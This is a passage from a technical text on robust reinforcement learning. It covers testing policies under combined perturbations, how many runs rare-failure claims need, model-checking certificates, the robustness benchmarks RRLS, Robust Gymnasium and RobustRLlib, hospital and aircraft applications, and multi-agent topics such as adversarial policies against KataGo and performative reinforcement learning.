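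Changing one parameter at a time misses failures that occur only when two parameters change together. The earlier cart has a mass of 10 kg and a motor force of 100 N. If it needs an acceleration of 7 m/s² to clear a ramp, it passes with 30% more mass (7.7 m/s²) and with 25% less force (7.5 m/s²), but fails with both changes (5.8 m/s²). Chen and colleagues combined changes in dynamics, timing and other factors in a hopping task and a pushing task. The strongest method trained by interaction and the strongest trained from a fixed dataset both fell below half of their nominal scores. In the hopping task, delays alone reduced the score by about two thirds, and the combination reduced it more than any single change did.

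With three parameters and five values each, a tester can try all 125 combinations. Ten parameters would need almost 10 million, which is why the procedure uses random draws and a search. The lowest score in a search is partly due to chance. If all 125 settings had the same true mean return of 3,000, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes, and the tester ran five episodes per setting, the lowest average would be about 2,420. Re-estimating the return from new episodes at that setting corrects the error. A coarse grid can make the worst case look better than it is, because the true worst case may lie between grid points.

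The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues tested a model that turns camera images into commands for a two-armed robot, which had to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its nominal level. A brightness change about seven times as large did almost no harm, and the model kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity. The real robot had an action delay of 83 milliseconds, according to its logs. This was the second of the four delay levels tested, so the tests included both shorter and longer delays.

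Measuring return alone can also miss a safety problem. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a policy trained with domain randomisation and one trained with an added penalty for uncertain safety outcomes both had a 99.6% success rate. But the policy trained with domain randomisation exceeded the limit on joint-related costs in every episode, while the one trained with the penalty stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

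Errors in the reward need a different test, because a frozen policy that does not observe rewards behaves the same however they change. Chen and colleagues therefore corrupt the reward during training and test the resulting policy in the nominal environment.

### How many runs a claim about rare failures needs

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, it completes $n$ runs without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

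$$n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac3p.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one run fails, the required number rises to about $4.7/p$. The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates the calculation.

Benchmarks use far fewer runs. Chen and colleagues train five policies with each method and run 20 episodes per policy in each test condition. Twenty episodes without failure only rule out failure rates above 14%. Pooling all 100 episodes lowers this bound to 3%, but the pooled figure describes the average of the five policies, and the deployed policy may be the worst of them. This many episodes is enough to compare average returns, which is what the benchmark does.

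The number of test runs needed grows with the number of conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of 200 conditions, a tester needs about 8,300 runs per condition without a failure, or 1.7 million in total. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a robot, and a result from a simulator applies only to the conditions as simulated.

### Certifying a small model

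If a model has a manageable number of states, a calculation can replace sampling. The model is usually written as an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. A probabilistic model checker then computes whether a precisely stated property holds for every choice of probabilities within those limits. Suilen and colleagues name PRISM and Storm as the main tools, and consider software for robust MDPs more mature in formal verification than in AI research.

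Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms. At each step it moves on with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85, falls with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and otherwise stays where it is and tries again. The requirement is that it crosses both rooms without falling with a probability of at least 0.9. Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain, a process with no more choices for the agent. If the robot moves on with probability $a$ and falls with probability $f$, its chance $x$ of crossing one room satisfies

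$$x=a+(1-a-f)\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{a}{a+f}.$$

The worst case is $a=0.75$ and $f=0.03$, which gives 0.962 for one room and 0.925 for both. The requirement therefore holds throughout the set, although a requirement of 0.95 would not. A checker does the same minimisation for models too large to solve by hand. It can also search for the policy with the best guarantee.

Besides the probability of reaching a goal, checkers can handle expected rewards and the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding certain states. They also accept more complex conditions, such as "after every alarm, the robot eventually returns to its base", written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For a stationary policy, the resulting chain has the same states as the MDP. A policy that uses its whole history is harder to check because, as Suilen and colleagues explain,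 its chain has infinitely many states.

The proof covers only models inside the set. If the true probability of falling is 0.05 and the robot moves on with probability 0.8, it succeeds only 88.6% of the time, and a reader could not tell this from the certificate. Nor does the proof cover hazards that the model leaves out, such as an open door. If the limits are confidence intervals that all hold at once with 95% confidence, the conclusion holds with at least 95% confidence.

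Numerical error can also make a certificate unreliable. These properties usually have no discount factor, so the earlier stopping rule for value iteration does not apply. Suppose a process reaches its goal with probability 0.0001 at each step and otherwise stays put, so that it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Value iteration from zero changes the estimate by only 0.0001 in the first sweep, so a program that stops when changes fall below 0.001 would report 0.0001. Suilen and colleagues list several variants of value iteration that address such problems, including interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound and stops when they are close enough.

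Using a separate interval for each probability can also make a certificate too pessimistic, because it ignores any link between the probabilities. In an example from Suilen and colleagues with two linked actions, this lowers the best guarantee from 75 to 55.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most neural-network policies are too large for this kind of certificate, so researchers compare them on shared sets of simulated tasks. *RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task varies up to three parameters, such as ground friction and the masses of body parts, though the pendulum task has only two. The tests run each policy on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values and measure its worst and average return.

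The comparison covered five training methods on five of the tasks, with ten training runs per method and five million steps per run. The ordinary method was TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and the other four build on it. M2TD3 gives the critic the simulator's parameters as an input and trains an adversary to pick the parameter values with the lowest estimated return. Scores are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each task, then averaged over tasks.

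| Training method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TD3) | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Disturbance forces (Pinto) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Perturbed actions (Tessler) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The ranking of the methods depends on whether they are compared by worst-case or average performance. M2TD3 has the best worst case and domain randomisation has the best average, as their objectives would suggest. Training with disturbance forces improved the worst case over TD3 but lowered the average, so a paper that reported only one measure could present it as a success or a failure, depending on which it chose.

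Differences between training runs make some of these results uncertain. On the task where a humanoid stands up, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1, with a reported spread of 3.32. This task also accounts for most of the poor score for perturbed actions, which would be −0.18 if the task were excluded. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 also had the advantage of training on the parameter ranges used in the tests. TD3 trained only on the reference values, and for the hopping robot, the reference torso mass of 3.53 lies outside the listed range of 0.1 to 3. The table therefore shows how well methods use a known range, but not how well they handle an unexpected one.

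The suite's results also show why a policy's score against its training adversary is weak evidence of robustness. On the running robot, the policy trained with perturbed actions earned 10,990 against its own adversary, but its worst-case score under changed friction and masses was −0.10, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of perturbation. The benchmark has over 60 tasks, including some with safety limits and some with several agents. It can disturb the agent's observations, the rewards, the actions and the environment. The disturbances can be random, adversarial, or changes to the robot's body or surroundings, and the tester decides how often they occur.

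The experiments test ordinary, robust, safety-constrained and multi-agent methods, and the results are mostly learning curves. On the running robot, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 in the observations or actions quickly reduced the returns of PPO, an ordinary method. Returns fell further when the noise appeared only during testing. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. RSC, which trains on altered versions of past experience, was more stable than two other robust methods on two tasks where irrelevant features, such as an object's colour, changed together with relevant ones.

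Gu and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary. It received the robot's state and reward and returned a falsified state. This lowered PPO's performance more than uniform random noise with the same nominal limits. However, their example code states the limits only in the prompt and doesn't check that the output stays within them, so larger perturbations could account for part of the difference.

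*RobustRLlib*, the successor from 2026, puts more weight on comparing methods. It includes 17 robust algorithms, six ordinary ones and 273 test configurations, and it adds delays, visual changes and more advanced robots. It concludes that the kind of change a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it does best. Domain randomisation led under changed dynamics, its intended target, but also under delays. A method trained against false observations led under false observations and perturbed actions. Among methods that learn from fixed datasets, the leaders varied, and most gains over the ordinary versions were small.

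The method that was trained against false observations used about five million steps, compared with two million for PPO, and its policy could use the last 100 steps on most tasks. Chen and colleagues kept these settings because the original paper had used them, but some of the method's lead may come from longer training or from memory. The benchmark's main scores are averages over configurations, so they do not show how methods rank in their worst case. *RRLS* remains the better choice for comparing worst cases, although it covers far fewer perturbations.

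None of these benchmarks is standard yet. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the two older ones as relatively young, with limited adoption.

### Hospital transfers and aircraft routing

In applied work, the drawback of a robust policy is often greater use of some resource rather than a lower return. Grand-Clément and co-authors used data from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California to study when a hospital should move a patient from an ordinary ward to intensive care, before the patient's condition becomes critical. In their MDP, the state measures how ill the patient is, and the action is to transfer the patient or wait.

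It is uncertain how patients' conditions will develop on the ward. The uncertainty set links the severity levels through a few common factors, because separate limits for each level would make the policy too cautious. Under fairly general assumptions, the best nominal policy and the best robust policy each transfer every patient above a severity threshold. The robust policy's threshold is the same or lower, so it transfers at least as many patients.

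As a simplified example with invented scores, suppose a hospital must choose between transferring a patient and waiting. A transfer scores 80, recovery on the ward 100 and a sudden deterioration there 20. With a nominal deterioration probability of 0.2, waiting has an expected score of 84, so the hospital waits. If the probability could be as high as 0.3, the expected score of waiting is only 76 in the worst case, so the robust choice is to transfer. Transferring scores 4 less than waiting if the nominal estimate is right and 4 more if the upper limit is.

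The larger drawback of the robust threshold is that it uses more intensive care beds. A hospital with spare beds can accept this more easily than a full one, where an early transfer may take the bed of someone who needs it more. In simulations based on the hospital data, small changes in the parameters noticeably affected mortality, length of stay and the number of occupied beds, but these simulations do not establish how many lives the policy would save in practice.

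Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) tested their version of robust dynamic programming on the problem of routing an aircraft around storms that may block its path. The storms develop according to estimated transition probabilities, and the aircraft can change course as the weather changes. The uncertainty sets contain the probabilities that are reasonably consistent with the data, as measured by likelihood or relative entropy. The robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal one, even when the designer had only a crude guess of the amount of uncertainty. It also took almost no extra computation. They did not test the strategy on real flights.

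### Signs that a claim of robustness is weak

- The test ranges are the same as the training ranges, or the paper does not state them.
- The tests change only one parameter at a time.
- The only adversary in the tests is the one that the policy trained against.
- The paper reports a worst case without the nominal return, or an average without the worst case.
- The robust policy also wins by a wide margin without any perturbation, which suggests that the ordinary one was poorly trained.
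- The robust method had more training steps, a policy with memory or a more favourable rule for choosing the final version.
- The results come from the best training run, or the spread between runs is larger than the difference between methods.
- The paper reports no failures but does not give the number of runs.
- A formal proof comes without the source of its probability limits.
- The perturbations are easy to simulate, but nobody has compared them with measurements from the real system.

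## How robustness to other agents differs

The tests in the last section mostly disturb the environment, but many real environments also contain other agents, such as drivers, traders and rival programs. Robust planning already calculates with an imaginary opponent, so it can treat a real agent as part of nature if the agent's behaviour is fixed or its interests are exactly opposed to the learner's. In other cases, treating agents this way can give results that are far too pessimistic or far too optimistic.

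### Nature as a player in a game

A stochastic game is an MDP with several players, in which the rewards and transition probabilities depend on everyone's actions. Shapley introduced the model in 1953. If there are two players and one always gains what the other loses, the game is zero-sum. Satia and Lave noted the resemblance to robust planning in 1973. Grand-Clément gives the exact construction for (s,a)-rectangular sets:

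1. In state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$. It earns nothing yet, and the game moves to an intermediate state $(s,a)$.
2. There, nature chooses a distribution $p$ from $\mathcal U_{s,a}$.
3. The agent earns the reward, nature loses the same amount, and the game draws the next state from $p$.

One step of the MDP now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is $\sqrt\gamma$. Each reward also arrives one move late, so the construction divides it by $\sqrt\gamma$. With the machine's discount factor of 0.9, the factor per move is 0.949, and the reward of 10 for running fast becomes 10.54. Shapley's equation for the value of this game is then the robust Bellman equation. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) points out that both founding papers of 2005 already describe the construction.

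The game gives both players more freedom than a robust MDP does. Nature may randomise its choice of distribution and change it on every visit, based on the full history. The agent sees which distributions nature chose in the past, whereas in a robust MDP it sees only states and its own actions. For discounted returns and closed, bounded uncertainty sets, these differences don't change the value, because neither player needs to randomise or remember the past.

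For s-rectangular sets, the agent and nature move at the same time. Nature, like the agent, may then need to randomise, but if the set is convex, the average of its random choices is also in the set and has the same effect. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that training against learned disturbances is the turn-based game if the adversary's network receives the agent's current action as an input, and the simultaneous one otherwise.

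The extra freedom does matter when the objective is the average reward per step. In simultaneous games with this objective, a player may need to remember the other player's past moves to play well, and nature in a robust MDP cannot do this. Grand-Clément warns that results about such games therefore do not carry over directly to robust MDPs.

The conversion also works in the other direction. According to *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025), any finite zero-sum stochastic game gives an s-rectangular robust MDP, whose uncertainty set contains all the transitions the second player can produce by mixing its actions. A real opponent therefore fits the robust framework if its interests are exactly opposed to the agent's and we know its possible actions.

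### Folding a fixed agent into the transitions

An agent that follows a fixed policy doesn't need a game at all. Suppose the other agent takes action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\sigma(b|s)$. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities

$$\bar P(s'|s,a)=\sum_b\sigma(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b),$$

and the rewards average in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a doorway that people also use. It can proceed, which earns 1 if the doorway is free and 0 if somebody steps into it, or give way, which earns 0.5. If people step in 10% of the time, the robot can treat them like a door that jams 10% of the time. Proceeding is then worth 0.9.

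Suppose the other agent's action probabilities change by at most $d$ in total variation in every state. We can couple its old and new behaviour so that both take the same action with probability at least $1-d$. When the actions agree, the distributions over next states are the same, so the folded transition probabilities change by at most $d$. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves this bound. It follows from the general fact, also used in *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026), that passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the distance between them.

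A total variation ball of radius $d$ around the folded transition probabilities thus covers small random slips by the other agent. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward also changes by at most $d$, which the planner has to allow for separately. If ten other agents each independently depart from their usual behaviour 1% of the time, the radius has to be $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 0.096. A Kullback-Leibler ball may not be enough, because a slip can lead to a state that never occurred before.

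Another agent is harder to treat as part of the environment if it has memory. If its memory has finitely many states and the learner can see them, the learner can add them to the state of the MDP. Otherwise, as Garrido-Merchán explains, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, even though the other agent's rule never changes.

### What a fixed uncertainty set leaves out

Other agents may respond to the learner's policy. If the robot always gives way, people soon stop looking and step into the doorway 80% of the time. The bound on the folded transitions still holds, but $d$ is now 0.7. Data collected under one policy also misrepresents what would happen under another.

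The other agents may also be learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the return of an unchanged policy can then rise or fall because the others have updated their policies, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. This is worse than dynamics that drift independently of the agent, because each learner's update can cause the other to change again.

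People also behave consistently from one place to the next. A driver who keeps left on one street will keep left on the next, so we need to see this only once to know what to expect everywhere. A rectangular set allows the worst case to be left on one street and right on the next, so the robust planner gains nothing from the observation.

Finally, other agents have their own goals, whereas nature is modelled as an adversary that only tries to lower the agent's return. When the agents' interests differ but are not opposed, the minimum in the Bellman equation has no obvious replacement. One could use a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own, but a game may have several equilibria with different values. Assuming full cooperation can be equally misleading. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the agent's highest possible reward is 9, but it receives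 0 in both equilibria without randomisation.

### A coordination game

Suppose two agents meet in a corridor, and each keeps to its own left or its own right. If they choose the same side, they pass and both earn 1. Otherwise they collide and both earn 0. An agent that treats its partner as nature faces the same calculation as in the earlier one-state example with two possible reward functions. Its best choice is to toss a coin, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2.

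A shared convention, such as "keep left", earns a reward of 1. The robust calculation cannot produce this solution because it does not represent that the partner also wants to pass. Averaging over partners does not produce it either, because if left-going and right-going partners are equally likely, every choice has an expected reward of 1/2.

When the same two agents meet repeatedly, the result depends on how both of them behave. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

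| Behaviour | Expected return |
|---|---|
| One agent tosses a coin at every meeting, with any partner | 5 |
| One agent tosses a coin, then copies a partner who never changes sides | 9.5 |
| Both toss a coin, then copy each other's last choice | 5 |
| Both toss coins until they match, then stay on that side | 9.1 |
| Both follow the same convention | 10 |

Copying the side a partner chose last time works well if the partner always chooses the same side, but badly if the partner is also a copier. If two copiers collide at their first meeting, both switch sides and collide again at every later meeting. A rule that is nearly optimal against a fixed but unknown environment can therefore fail when the other agent uses it too.

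A mistake can also be much worse than a missed reward. Garrido-Merchán discusses a game in which both players receive the amount in the table.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robust choice is C, which guarantees at least 0. A learner whose partner is still exploring at random also prefers C, because its average reward is 1.3, while the other two actions average −3.3 and −4.7. Two such agents end up with 4, whereas a planner controlling both would immediately choose A for each and get 10. If two joint plans were equally good, separate agents would still need a convention to choose the same one.

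One might instead train the agent against a learned partner that tries to lower its return. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain that this fails in cooperative tasks because the partner sabotages the task and the agent learns nothing. In their small example, one of the partner's actions gives a reward of −1 whatever the agent does. They therefore allow only rational partners, whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the agent could follow. This rules out the sabotage, and the agent can then guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by choosing each of its two actions with equal probability. A rational partner might still follow either convention, so this guarantee is well below what the two could get by agreeing on one.

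### Strong average play and trained opponents

In a zero-sum game the worst case is the right objective, but large games are too complex for anyone to compute it. Developers usually train a policy by self-play, where it plays against copies of itself, and measure its win rate against ordinary opponents. That win rate can be very weak evidence of how the policy does in the worst case. In a two-state game from Garrido-Merchán, one policy is worth 6.7 against a particular fixed opponent but −1.3 against the opponent best suited to beat it, while another policy could guarantee 4.7.

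In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in simulated humanoid robots. They took policies that others had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps, froze them, and trained new opponents to beat them. Because a frozen policy can be treated as part of the transitions, training an opponent was an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and it took less than 3% as many steps as the original training. In a game where one robot has to run past another, the blocker trained this way won 86% of the time without standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

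Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the runner's losses, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. Seeing the trained blocker's body hurt the runner's play, and a version of the runner that could not see the opponent's position won 99% of games against that blocker. The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing. It won 88% of games against one policy but only 62% and 45% against two others, fewer than normal opponents won. Further training against the trained blocker protected the runner from that blocker, but Gleave and colleagues could then train a different one that beat the runner.

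Adversarial opponents can also beat players that are much better at their games than these robots were. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet it loses to amateurs, because it relies on inducing one kind of serious blunder and otherwise plays badly.

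Later work tried to remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences and trained new opponents against each:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** The defended program never lost to the original opponent, but a retrained version of that opponent won 92% of games.
- **Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.** The final program beat the opponents from earlier rounds. One new opponent won 90% of games, and another won 81% after less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.
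- **A different type of neural network.** Opponents could still exploit the same general weakness.

The defences helped somewhat. Against KataGo's network from May 2024, which had much more training of the first kind, the best new opponent won 56% of games when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. Losing that often to an opponent with a narrow trick is still a poor result for a program far stronger than the best human players.

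Self-play can be better than no opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in fighting games such as Street Fighter, a policy trained only in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all those trained for two players. However, the two-player methods did not produce policies that resisted exploitation either.

Unlike random perturbations, a trained opponent searches for rare situations that the policy handles badly and steers the game into them. Suppose a policy blunders in one position in a million, and ordinary games almost never reach one. The earlier calculation of how many runs are needed to rule out a failure rate assumes that the test conditions resemble those in use. If an opponent can reach the bad position at will, millions of ordinary games without a loss are no evidence that the policy will hold up against it. The appropriate test is to freeze the policy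 and train new opponents against it. This gives only a lower limit on how exploitable the policy is, because a better opponent may exist.

Outside zero-sum games, being exploitable isn't always a flaw. Gleave and colleagues note that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving. A car that always brakes to avoid a collision lets aggressive drivers cut in, but risking a collision would be worse.

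### Robust Markov games

A robust Markov game combines uncertain dynamics with several players. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011) defined a version for any number of players in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*. None of the players knows the true rewards and transition probabilities, and each plans for its own worst case. If only the transitions are uncertain and the players jointly follow the policy $\pi$, player $i$'s robust value satisfies

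$$V_i(s)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\Big[r_i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,\mathbf a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_i(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathbf a$ lists the actions of all players. Nature minimises separately for each player, so the players may plan for incompatible models. An umbrella seller and an ice-cream seller at the same market would plan for opposite weather. At an equilibrium, no player can raise its own robust value by changing only its own policy. Kardeş and his co-authors proved that equilibria exist and gave a mathematical program for computing them.

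The equilibrium protects each player against errors in the dynamics only while the other players keep to their policies. Robustness to these errors also does not determine which equilibrium to choose. For example, "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both still equilibria in a corridor with a slippery floor.

Zhang and co-authors (2020) and Shi and co-authors (2024) continued this work in reinforcement learning, where the number of joint actions became a central difficulty. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an algorithm for total variation balls whose sample complexity depends on the size of the largest individual action set, five in this example, instead of the number of joint actions. The algorithm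 needs a simulator, and its sample complexity grows with the fifth power of the episode length and with $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times in the single-agent results.

The algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. The players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The signal in the corridor could be a light that signals both agents to keep left or both to keep right. For problems with too many states to list, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) avoids the dependence on joint actions when a limited number of features describes the game.

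### Environments that react to the deployed policy

Often the designer cannot list the other agents, let alone their goals. Performative reinforcement learning summarises their reactions by making the environment depend on the policy, so an agent that deploys policy $\pi$ faces transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$. Mandal and co-authors proposed this model in 2023. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives two typical cases, recommendations that change what people like and traffic routing that changes where congestion occurs.

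A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is judged in the environment it brings about. In the doorway example, if people step in 10% of the time when the robot always proceeds and 80% of the time when it always gives way, both policies are stable. When the robot always proceeds, proceeding earns 0.9 and giving way would earn 0.5. When it always gives way, giving way earns 0.5 and proceeding would earn 0.2. The robot earns more by always proceeding, so always giving way is stable but not performatively optimal.

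Retraining on new data does not correct the wrong choice, because a robot that gives way collects data showing that giving way is best. Robust planning makes this worse. If the uncertainty set covers both possibilities, proceeding guarantees 0.2 and giving way guarantees 0.5, so the robust robot gives way. The guarantee of 0.5 is correct, but the robot's caution teaches people to step in front of it, which brings about the bad case.

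According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work used repeated retraining and aimed only for stable policies. Methods that aim for the optimum need further assumptions about the problem. The usual guarantee for repeated retraining also requires the environment to change only slightly when the policy changes slightly, and Mandal notes that other agents often violate this. For example, if thieves always go to whichever of two sites a guard watches less, a guard who increases the time spent at the first site from 49% to 51% sends them all to the second.

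In this case, there may be no stable single policy, but a mixture of policies can be nearly stable. If the guard chooses each day between giving the first site a 51% share and a 49% share, and the thieves respond to that day's policy, the guard catches them 49% of the time. No fixed policy would have caught more than 50% of the same thieves.

Mandal shows that mixtures solve only part of the problem when transitions also react. A simple learning rule always reaches local stability, however abruptly the environment reacts, and the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Local stability weights the value of possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state, so it can miss a better plan that leads through states they rarely reach. In one example, local stability holds exactly, yet for every mixture some fixed policy would do substantially better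 in the same environments.

To rule out such alternatives, Mandal limits how far the transition probabilities can differ between deployed policies. If the limit is $\epsilon_P$, the learner can reduce the gap to about $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. When the learner observes only its own trajectories, no algorithm can always get below about $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 0.01, ignoring constants, these bounds are 9 and 0.09 on a scale that runs to 10. Even when the reaction is weak, current algorithms therefore guarantee much less than might be possible.
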